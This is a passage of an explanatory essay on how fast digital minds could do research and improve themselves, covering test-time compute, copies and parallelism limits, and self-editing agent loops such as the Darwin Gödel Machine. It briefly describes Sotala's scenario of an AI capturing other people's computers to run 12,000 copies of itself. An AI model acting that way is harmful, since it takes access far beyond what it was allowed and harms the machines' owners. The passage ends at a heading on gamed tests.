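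More recent agent systems, which use tools and work on a task over many steps, keep improving for much longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four of them between 100,000 and 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. For a human, 100 million tokens corresponds to between four months and two years of nonstop thinking. Every system was still improving at the end, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked early and then kept shrinking.

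That comparison used a version of the Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The scale has no upper limit, so the slowdown is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scoring. The value of separate attempts can also be calculated exactly on this scale. If one team makes ten times as many independent attempts as another, and each submits its best, the first team is ten times as likely to have the best attempt overall, so making ten times as many attempts is worth 400 points. An operator with a fixed number of tokens would do best to let an agent continue as long as making its attempt ten times longer adds more than 400 points, and to spend the remaining tokens on new attempts. This assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best.

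A plateau matters more if the model has failed to consider the right approach than if it has solved everything it could. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) is especially relevant to self-improvement because it examined agents whose task was to train other models. On a set of school mathematics problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On short programming problems, the first half added 51.8 points and the second half 9.8. These figures alone prove little, because easy tests leave little room for late gains. But more tokens also brought "more refinement, not better decisions" on harder tasks that needed a strategy the agent had not started with.

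*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also finds little evidence that existing methods for working longer on one line of thought solve problems that separate attempts could not. It attributes this to "attractors", answers that a model keeps returning to because small changes do not improve them. Mixing models allowed the process to escape these attractors, and it then found 3.3 percentage points more correct answers than separate attempts did. This modest gain suggests that part of the limit comes from how models search, not from what they are able to think of.

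Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told each model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits it had. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.

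The DeepSeek result does not show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because the model set its own reasoning length and may have written more when it was already going wrong. Its accuracy did not decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Claude's accuracy fell under both conditions. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones they studied.

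Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, report a decline on ordinary problems too. On 60 competition mathematics problems, two models did best at about 12,000 tokens and slightly worse at 16,000. The stronger model's score fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about half a problem. The paper describes a single run with no random variation, which cannot produce a difference of half a problem, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

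The point at which gains flatten varies widely, from hours of subjective time in the programming study to beyond the longest runs in the agent study. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) looked for this point in Anthropic and OpenAI models on seven benchmarks, with and without feedback on their scores. It concludes that tests with a fixed token budget give an incomplete picture of what models can achieve, and that they may miss more as models advance. A plateau measured in one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to where gains will flatten in the next.

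These results concern a single problem. If each tenfold increase in thinking improves an answer by the same amount, going from s = 1 to s = 1,000 adds three equal improvements, and going on to s = 1,000,000 adds only three more. But a fast mind could divide a thousand years of thinking among a thousand problems, spending a year on each. If the problems were equally useful and needed no outside information, it would achieve a thousand times as much as it would by spending a year on one of them. Such a mind seems much more likely to produce decades of research in a few days through a long series of ordinary advances than by thinking extraordinarily deeply about one problem.

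### Using a very long subjective life

A mind that works through a thousand problems in sequence also has to stay productive for a thousand subjective years. Hanson doubts that an emulated human could. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical one would have to retire after roughly a subjective century, because its mind would have become too fragile to compete with younger workers. At s = 1,000, a subjective century takes about five weeks of real time.

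Vinge gives much longer periods. He thinks a human-equivalent mind running a million times faster than normal would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at that speed is more than 50,000 subjective years. In the same essay he argues that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, which at that speed is only a day or two of outside time. None of these numbers has been tested, because nobody has lived that long.

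An em would not have a deteriorating body, so its operators could presumably leave out the diseases and cell damage that make human brains decline. Hanson's claim depends instead on whether learning itself makes a mind rigid. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list discussion from 2016, one participant compares an old mind to old software. Programmers add to a large system for years, until every change risks breaking something else. They can try to reorganise it, but the participant says this is very hard and only partly successful. If minds age in the same way, repairing an em's simulated cells would not restore its flexibility, because the rigidity would lie in the connections that hold its knowledge and skills.

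The simplest remedy is to save an em at the height of its abilities, perhaps at a subjective age of 40, and return to that copy whenever the working version becomes too inflexible. Hanson goes further and expects most ems to be short-lived copies made for a single task. But a restarted em remembers nothing that happened after the save. It has to learn its predecessor's results from notes, and it may not understand why its predecessor rejected an idea.

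The time lost to restarts depends on how long catching up takes. Suppose an em can work for 50 subjective years after each restart and needs the first 10 to learn what earlier versions discovered, leaving 80% of its time for new work. If the record of discoveries grew until it took 40 years to absorb, that share would fall to 20%. A thousand years of research would require 20 of these 50-year careers. It would resemble a series of human generations more than one very long lifetime, and would depend just as much on good teaching and records.

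Ordinary use does not change the weights of today's language models, so a model that has answered a billion questions is no more rigid than a new one. The difficulty arises within a single long task, as the record of the model's own work grows. Under the standard design, the computation needed to relate each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length, so a chain twice as long needs about four times as much. Zhang and colleagues found that when answers averaged about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took roughly four hours on 256 A100 chips, so they used many shorter rounds instead of one very long chain.

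A long record of its own reasoning can also mislead a model. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) forced two small models to continue reasoning after they would normally have stopped, and their accuracy became unstable. It was steadier when the models kept only a changing selection of their earlier thoughts in memory.

Restarting is also much easier for a language model than for an em. Its operator can open a new session with the same weights with very little effort, and the model does not need to relearn its profession. But it loses whatever it worked out in the old session unless it left notes. If the new session reads all of those notes, it may pick up the old one's mistakes along with its discoveries, and if it reads none, it is just another separate attempt.

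## What copies add to speed

An operator can run more than one copy of a language model at the same time, and could do the same with an emulation. With enough hardware, operators could run a million copies. Many forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend more on the number of copies than on how fast each one thinks.

### Copying a trained mind

Human researchers take a long time to produce. Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a child takes nine months to gestate and usually needs another two to three decades before it can do productive work. Raising a child to age 18 in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 at the time. Copying a digital mind is quick and costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it, and the copy starts with everything the original knew.

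Training or scanning the original may cost a great deal, but it is a one-time expense, however many copies follow. After that, hardware limits how many digital minds can run. Doubling the hardware doubles that number, and so does a software improvement that halves the computing each copy needs. According to Forethought's March 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, shortly after AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

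Sotala also considers a digital mind that takes over other people's computers. He assumes that it needs 10¹³ operations a second, that it captures no more machines than the best malware of his day, and that each machine is a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 personal computer. It could then run about 12,000 copies of itself.

Hanson has argued since 1994, in work that Sotala summarises, that copying would transform the labour market. An extra copy is profitable as long as it earns more than its hardware costs, so owners would keep making copies until wages fell to that level. Copies of the mind willing to work for the lowest wage could fill every job of its type, so copies of a few individuals might do most of the work in a profession. A scientific field staffed this way would have very few independent opinions.

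### Groups of copies that act as one organism

Copies might cooperate better than humans do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related emulations whose members would accept being deleted to serve the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for colonies of social insects.

People are at their best for only part of the day. A superorganism could save an emulation in its most productive state, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, the superorganism would have one copy learn the necessary material, then save that copy and use it for each part of the work.

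That gain happens only once, and Shulman expects more from experiments in education. No university can teach the same student calculus in a thousand different ways and compare the results, but a superorganism could give each of thousands of copies a different course and test them all. It could then start each new round from the previous round's best performer, so the gains could accumulate.

Copies of one saved state also begin with the same motives. Large human groups have trouble with free riders, who leave the work to others because their own share makes so little difference. Sotala expects copies that share a goal system and have no interest in their own survival to cooperate without free riding or the need to police it. He also expects copies to misunderstand each other less, because they attach very similar concepts to the same words. If experience began to change a copy's values, the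 superorganism could replace it with a fresh one.

Hanson disputes much of this in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that minds with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly, and he thinks property rights, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the gains Shulman describes. His objection to constantly replacing copies matters more for research. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to a single version could therefore innovate much less. The version that does best on average may also be much worse at each task than a specialist.

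Hanson accepts that all the workers on some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensively trained em, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. He and Shulman disagree about how far this extends. Copies that stay alike can coordinate more easily, but they learn less as a group than copies that diverge. A research group would probably have to tolerate more divergence than a group that processes tax returns, because its output depends on what its members learn.

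### The critical path

Copies cannot start a step before they have the results it needs, however well they cooperate. A project's critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, sets the least time the project can take, no matter how many workers it has.

Suppose a project needs 1,000 days of work in all and has a critical path of 50 days. The table gives the shortest possible clock time if the rest of the work divides perfectly and nobody has to wait for anything outside the project.

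| Researchers | Speed of each | Shortest clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 1 | 1,000 days |
| 20 | s = 1 | 50 days |
| 1,000 | s = 1 | 50 days |
| 50 | s = 20 | 2.5 days |
| 1 | s = 1,000 | 1 day |

The last three teams can do the same amount of thinking per clock day, but one of them takes 50 times as long as another. Going from 20 copies to 1,000 saves no time, because the steps that must be done in order already take 50 days.

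Computer scientists call a version of this limit Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds. If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, n processors finish it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one. With f = 0.9, a thousand processors are 9.9 times as fast as one, and adding more can never raise that above 10. With f = 0.99, a thousand processors are 91 times as fast.

Sotala points out that people often use extra processors to take on a larger problem, while the part that must run in sequence stays about the same size. So even if a thousand copies can't finish a project any sooner, they could finish a much larger one in the same time.

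Copies can also shorten some work that looks sequential. If a researcher has ten methods to try, only one of which works, and each takes a week to test, testing them in turn takes 5.5 weeks on average. Ten copies can test them all in one week. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a Manhattan Project-style effort could build AGI, makes the same distinction about money. A large programme can pursue several approaches at once and survive the failure of some, but extra investment has much less effect when sub-problems depend on one another.

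Copies can work ahead while an experiment runs. If it has ten possible results, ten copies could each prepare for a different one. But if every result leads to ten more possibilities, preparing two steps ahead takes 100 copies and preparing six steps ahead takes a million. When a chess program looks further ahead, the number of positions it has to consider grows in the same way.

### Speed and numbers compared

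Economists often summarise the losses from working in parallel with a single exponent, λ (lambda). If N times as many researchers work at once, they make N^λ times the progress. At λ = 1, doubling the researchers doubles the progress. At lower values, progress less than doubles because the researchers get in one another's way, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect.

| λ | Progress with 10 times as many researchers | With 1,000 times as many | With 1,000,000 times as many | Increase in researchers needed for 1,000 times the progress |
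|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 126× | 15,800× | 19,300× |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | 1 million× |
| 0.4 | 2.5× | 16× | 251× | 32 million× |

Speed avoids this penalty. If everything a project needs runs 1,000 times faster, including the researchers, their tests and their experiments, the project progresses exactly 1,000 times as fast, because the same work, meetings and wasted effort all take a thousandth of the time. With λ = 0.4, 1,000 times as many researchers make progress only about 16 times as fast.

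This comparison overstates the advantage of speed in two ways. A value of 0.4 is a pessimistic assumption, near the bottom of the range used in this debate. And if the researchers speed up but their experiments do not, the fast team will spend much of its time waiting for results.

Artificial researchers could be both fast and numerous. If nothing else held them back, N copies at speed-up factor s would make s × N^λ times the progress of one human-speed researcher. A thousand copies at s = 50 would make about 800 times the progress if λ = 0.4, and 50,000 times if λ = 1.

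λ also determines whether an operator with a fixed amount of hardware should run many copies or fewer, faster ones. Hanson's ems lose no total thinking when fewer of them run faster, so a few fast ems would make more progress than many slow ones whenever λ is below 1. Language models do lose some total thinking. In Steinhardt's formula, the hardware for 1,000 instances could instead run one instance 100 times as fast. At λ = 0.4, the 1,000 instances make 16 times the progress of one at the original speed, while the single fast instance makes 100 times. The two choices are equal at λ = 2/3, and above that value the 1,000 instances make more progress.

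### Blind spots that copies share

A value of λ estimated from human researchers may be too high for copies, because humans differ from one another. A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, an online announcement of a paper, raised this problem. If each copy takes one page of search results and follows the references that look interesting, the copies will read many of the same papers, because the references overlap and the copies have the same interests. Every copy will also neglect any line of research that the original mind thinks has little promise, and the commenter suggested that a billion Einsteins might ignore quantum physics for this reason.

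Better management can deal with the overlap, for instance by giving each copy a different reading list. A shared blind spot is harder to fix, because a manager who is also a copy has it too.

The loss can be large even when copies agree only slightly more often than independent people would. Suppose a manager averages N copies' estimates of how promising an approach is. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as one from N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent judges. A thousand copies are equivalent to a thousand independent judges if ρ = 0, but to only about five if ρ = 0.2, and using a million copies would still give about five. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and real correlations would vary with the question and with how differently the copies had been working.

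Errors that all the copies share do less harm once someone runs an experiment, because the result doesn't depend on what the copies believe. The greater danger is that every copy wrongly decides the experiment isn't worth running.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

If λ stays constant, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. At λ = 0.4, for example, 32 million times as many researchers would do nearly three years' work in a day. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, argues that this is implausible. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to help a factory make robots faster or more cheaply. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because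 they have to find improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably over several rounds.

His argument starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A company with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's design. More researchers therefore help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time, and combine the results.

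Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible. One example would be an accurate simulator of the robot factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Another is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for using them together. If a laboratory already has 10,000 researchers and can usefully employ only that many at once, another 990,000 would achieve nothing until better parallelization technology raised the limit.

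Trammell thinks that in the past the ceiling usually rose fast enough for a shortage of research inputs to matter more. Automation could reverse this by increasing the supply of researchers extremely quickly. The outcome would then depend on how fast the ceiling rose:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Effect once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as growth in effective research inputs | The conventional prediction of an explosion still holds |
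| Slower than growth in research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier advances | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate |

This makes past growth rates a less reliable guide to an intelligence explosion. Conventional models compare how fast AI algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If the algorithms improved more slowly than the effort grew, both conventional models and Trammell's predict that self-improvement on fixed inputs would not explode. If they improved faster, conventional models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology can improve.

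A company could not get past the ceiling by buying enough chips to try every possible version of a model at once. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. With today's storage technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure that held them all.

In realistic experiments, some computations must wait for earlier ones, a property Trammell calls serial depth. In a training run, for instance, each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs better technology, such as faster chips, to finish the steps in each one sooner.

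A million researchers must also coordinate so that their plans do not overlap and they can learn from one another's results. Finding ways to coordinate more researchers is itself a research problem, so the same limits apply to it.

Trammell agrees that AI systems may coordinate far more easily than humans. New instances can start with the same weights and background material, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to start rival companies. Switching from human to automated research might therefore raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. But if the population of researchers kept growing fast enough, it could still reach the new ceiling.

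Trammell gives a similar answer about diversity. Instances of the same model now have highly correlated biases. In his view, a hundred copies of Einstein could have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. But developers can change an artificial network much more easily than a brain, so with enough investment in training instances differently, he expects AI teams to become more diverse than human ones. Such teams might lose some of the easy coordination that comes from being identical. Shulman's superorganisms would avoid this loss by deleting copies before they diverged.

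Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, partly because AI systems could become better researchers as well as more numerous. His argument casts more doubt on when the explosion would happen than on whether it would. Adding researchers almost certainly hits some ceiling when the deadline is ten minutes away, but nobody knows how high that ceiling is over a month or a year. It might hold back progress as soon as automation began if it were a few thousand researchers, but not until much later if it were a billion. Trammell writes that the question has "barely been studied".

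### The Bun port

Software already provides examples of work that divides well. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee and co-founder of the JavaScript tool Bun, used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. This appears to be the 500,000-line translation that Genewein and colleagues list.

The original program had 535,496 lines, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner set up four working copies of the code and ran 16 instances of Claude on each, so 64 instances were writing at once. Two adversarial reviews checked every change for faults. The writing took about two days, and the original program averaged roughly 8,400 lines per instance.

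While writing, the instances did not run slow commands such as Rust's build tool. When they finished, none of the code compiled. Claude then worked through the program section by section and fixed about 1,600 errors in around 12 hours.

The project took 11 days. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he spent most of that time monitoring the work. He read the outputs himself to look for bugs, and had Claude change the process when he found problems.

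Anthropic says the port covered a million lines in less than two weeks, apparently counting the new Rust code rather than the original Zig. It also reports that individual developers there moved ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines to new languages within a month, a kind of project that used to take years. Anthropic sells Claude, so similar results from outside companies would be more convincing.

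Many more copies would probably not have finished the port much sooner. Writing took only two of the 11 days. If the other stages had still taken as long as they did, twice as many copies could have saved at most one day, and an unlimited number at most two.

Translation is also unusually easy to divide. The old program already specified what the new one had to do, so the instances could work on different files without first agreeing on a design. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks that worked regardless of the programming language. These could expose a mistake even if all 64 instances had made it, if the tests covered that behaviour. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* counts such quick feedback among the conditions that help a well-funded project move faster.

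Research often lacks these advantages. Someone looking for a better way to train AI systems has no finished version to translate, and the result of one experiment may determine what the next should be. Nobody can divide the work among copies until they know what its parts are. Some AI research is more like the port, such as rewriting code for a new chip or testing a known method with a hundred different settings. Copies should help most with that work, so the parts that are harder to divide would take up a larger share of a project's time.

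### How to measure the return on copies

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and the same amount of time. One candidate is improving the training efficiency of NanoGPT, open-source code for training small language models. Researchers could then see at what size the extra agents mostly repeated work or got in one another's way, and whether better coordination software made larger groups useful.

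A large group might perform poorly because its members duplicated one another's work, or because they used up the easy improvements and reached harder ones. Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same level of progress would help separate these causes, because each group would have made the same improvements. If 1,000 agents achieved in one hour what took a single agent 16 hours, λ would be about 0.4 over that range. The comparison would overstate the group's advantage if the single agent did not stay productive for all 16 hours.

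The programming study by Zhang and colleagues is weak evidence of what such an experiment might find. Running 16 lines of refinement at once solved only slightly more problems than running one. But each line worked on the whole problem, so the study measured the value of extra attempts more than the value of an organised team.

The history of improvements to NanoGPT is another source of evidence, suggested in the paper behind Trammell's essay. If most of the improvements work independently, a large group could have found them at the same time. But if each one helps only when the earlier ones are in place, researchers would probably have had to find them in sequence, and extra copies would have saved little time.

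## How a digital mind could change itself

Copies are useful for more than dividing up work. If a mind is a program, someone can change one copy of it, leave another as it was, and see which does better. The cycle has five steps:

1. Save the mind's current state.
2. Change something in a copy.
3. Give the copy and the original the same tests.
4. Keep the copy if it does better, and otherwise discard it.
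5. Repeat, starting from the version that won.

A mind good enough at research and programming could do all of this itself. A change that improved those skills should also help it find the next change.

An emulation could save a copy of itself before trying a change, then go back to that copy if the change did harm. People also change their own brains, by studying, sleeping, drinking coffee, taking drugs and occasionally having surgery, but they can't save a copy first. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. The seizures became rarer, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and nobody could undo the operation. Two copies of an emulation would also start out identical, so it could test a change on one and compare the result with the other. A person can't live through the same year twice, once with a drug and once without, so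 medical researchers need large groups of patients to average out the differences between them.

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines*, is an early design for a self-modifying program. It may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help it meet its goal. In practice, nobody can prove this for most useful changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a new testing tool to a programming system, which sounds helpful but might confuse the system. Working systems therefore try a change and measure the results.

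Luck affects those measurements. If the original solves 50% of tasks and the changed copy would solve 60% in the long run, each needs to attempt about 200 tasks before the gap is twice its standard error. If the copy would solve only 51%, each needs about 20,000. Once a mind has made its large improvements, it will need much longer tests to find the small ones.

### What there is to edit

Changes to some parts of a digital mind take much longer to test than changes to others. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several loops in which AI improves AI, from adjusting the software around a model to designing and manufacturing better chips, and notes that many of them could take months or years. The table gives rough estimates for changes to the mind itself.

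| What changes | Clock time to test one change | Plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and prompts around a language model | Minutes to hours | Large if the starting version is crude, then smaller |
| Code the mind runs on or works with | Seconds to hours | Many times faster if the code is inefficient, little if it is already close to the hardware's limits |
| Weights, through further training | Hours to weeks | Better skills in the areas the training covers |
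| The training procedure | Hours on a small model, far longer on a full-sized one | Possibly the largest, because the next model could be better at everything |
| Parameters of an emulation's neurons | Subjective days to years, divided by s | Unknown |

Better tools and prompts don't give a model new knowledge, but they can help it use the knowledge it has. Changing the weights alters the model itself, but takes longer. Each training step took four hours in the programming study described earlier, and at that rate 100 steps would take more than two weeks. Researchers can test a new training procedure on a small model first, but the improvement may not carry over to a large one.

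An emulation's operators could adjust how easily its neurons fire, how strongly they respond to a chemical such as dopamine, or how quickly its connections strengthen. Stimulant drugs already make crude changes of this kind, with modest benefits and many side effects. These settings have evolved over a long time, so a simple adjustment that made people much smarter would probably have spread already. But the brain also had to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Neither limit applies to an emulation, so changes such as adding neurons seem more promising than turning up an existing chemical.

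### Trials at the mind's own speed

Some effects of a change appear only after a long time. A modified researcher might solve puzzles faster in the first week but lose interest in every project by the sixth month. The only way to find out is to let the modified mind work for six months of its own time, which takes a fast mind less calendar time.

| Subjective length of trial | Clock time at s = 1 | At s = 50 | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
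|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 days | 3.4 hours | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| One year | 1 year | 7.3 days | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
| Ten years | 10 years | 73 days | 3.7 days | 5.3 minutes |

Speed matters more here than in most research because the trials have to follow one another. If each round starts from the winner of the last, 30 trials of one subjective year each take 30 years for a mind at s = 1, however many copies it has. At s = 1,000 they take 11 days. Extra copies only let the mind test more changes in each round. A mind at s = 1,000 could also be more cautious, following a risky change for ten subjective years and still having the result in under four days.

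This works only if everything in the trial speeds up together. A modified engineer can spend a year on design problems in a virtual office, but if the job involves ordinary people or real laboratories, the trial slows to their pace. Language models have a similar problem when a test requires them to run other programs.

Retraining causes a bigger delay. Suppose each change requires 30 clock days of retraining, followed by a trial lasting one subjective year. At s = 1,000, the full cycle takes a little over 30 days, and making the mind another thousand times faster saves less than nine hours. The clock time per cycle is the loop's generation time, and here nearly all of it depends on the training hardware. Many changes to an emulation would avoid this delay. Its simulated brain might need weeks of subjective time to adjust to a new setting, but that would take less clock time as the emulation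 ran faster.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Researchers have already automated the cycle for the software around a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves coding agents, which are language models that can read, write and run programs. It began with one agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

In each of 80 iterations, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, analyzed a task the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent then wrote that improvement into its own code. The resulting child attempted 10 programming tasks, and if it could still edit code, it joined the archive and attempted 50 more. The best children then attempted another 140.

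The system did not always choose the best agent as the parent. An agent's chance of selection was proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that could still edit code. An agent that solved half the tasks and had no such children was about ten times as likely to be chosen as a childless one that solved a fifth. After nine or ten working children, it had lost that advantage. This gave weak agents a chance to lead somewhere, and the ancestors of the final agent included two that scored worse than their own parents.

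The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Iterations ran two at a time and took roughly eight hours each. A human programmer might have made many of the improvements, such as replacing a specific piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best.

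Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the first agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

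The third row is the most relevant to recursive improvement. When the first agent made every change, and so never got better at making changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. At most about a third of the full system's gain came from improved agents making better improvements. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap on that benchmark.

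The language model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the final one solved 59.5%. But with a different model, the agent developed on Polyglot beat the first agent by only a little over one percentage point, so those improvements seem to have suited one particular model.

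### Systems that edit more of the loop

Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, but these systems used different language models, so the scores don't show which has the best improvement process.

Several of the successors changed how the system decides what to edit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agent with the best score may not produce the best descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, reviewed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore judges each agent by its descendants. Earlier systems usually based an edit on one agent's failure on one task, but the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons between tasks and between related agents.

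Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further by letting the system rewrite its own procedure for finding improvements. They tested it on predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and on writing the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. Accuracy on the papers rose from 0% to 71%, and the robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the procedure stayed fixed, the system reached only 0% and 0.213.

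The starting score of 0% exaggerates the improvement, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 59% and 0.348, which was not statistically significantly different from the self-edited system. When the researchers moved the evolved procedures to a new task, grading mathematical proofs, those procedures produced substantially better agents within 50 attempts, while the original procedure produced almost no improvement. This result is more relevant to self-improvement than the earlier scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, because the language models and the tests stayed fixed.

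*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that tried to improve an agent that does AI research. In eight days, it proposed 99 rewrites of the agent and accepted seven. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people at Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², had developed over two years scored 0.749.

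Luck alone would produce several acceptances. If 100 equally good agents received scores that differed only by chance, a new agent would beat the best score so far about four times on average. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. The better evidence is that the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tests.

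However, the human-built agent wrote all the rewrites in that run. The researchers then put an improved agent in charge of the rewrites and compared it with the human-built one, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. This comparison matters more than the benchmark scores because an improvement loop can speed up only if better agents are also better at making improvements.

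### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to take a program that trains a small AI model and make that program run as fast as possible while still passing the original checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

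The task is only one part of a self-improvement loop. People choose the goal and the checks, and the model that does the work doesn't change as a result. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a speed-up in real training. Engineers have already worked for years on a company's main training code, so it presumably offers much less room for improvement. The figures also can't be converted into a speed-up factor because they don't include how long Claude took to do the work.

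They do show rapid progress on work that would help the self-improvement loop. If retraining takes up most of each cycle, faster training code shortens that step, which faster thinking alone can't do.

### Editing something nobody designed

Programmers can usually read a program they want to improve. Brains and trained networks are harder to understand, because they come with no documentation and one connection may contribute to thousands of abilities. People recognise faces without knowing how they do it, and a digital mind may know just as little about its own workings.

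Improvement doesn't always require understanding, though. Training improves a network by calculating which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and nobody needs to know what the weight does. But this works only if the computer can trace a score back through the network. Nobody has a formula that traces the quality of a year's research back to individual neurons, so an emulation's operators would probably have to make changes and wait for the results.

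An emulation that changed itself by trial and error could waste many trials. The Darwin Gödel Machine was changing readable software, yet only 51.3% of the agents it produced could still edit code. Arbitrary changes to a brain model would probably do worse. An emulation would at least be much easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could record every simulated neuron, return to the same moment, change one thing and run it again. They might eventually learn which changes to try, but this would be a large research project.

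Repeated editing can also make a readable system harder to understand. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which parts of their final agent improved its performance and which were useless leftovers from earlier edits.

### Gamed tests and gradual drift

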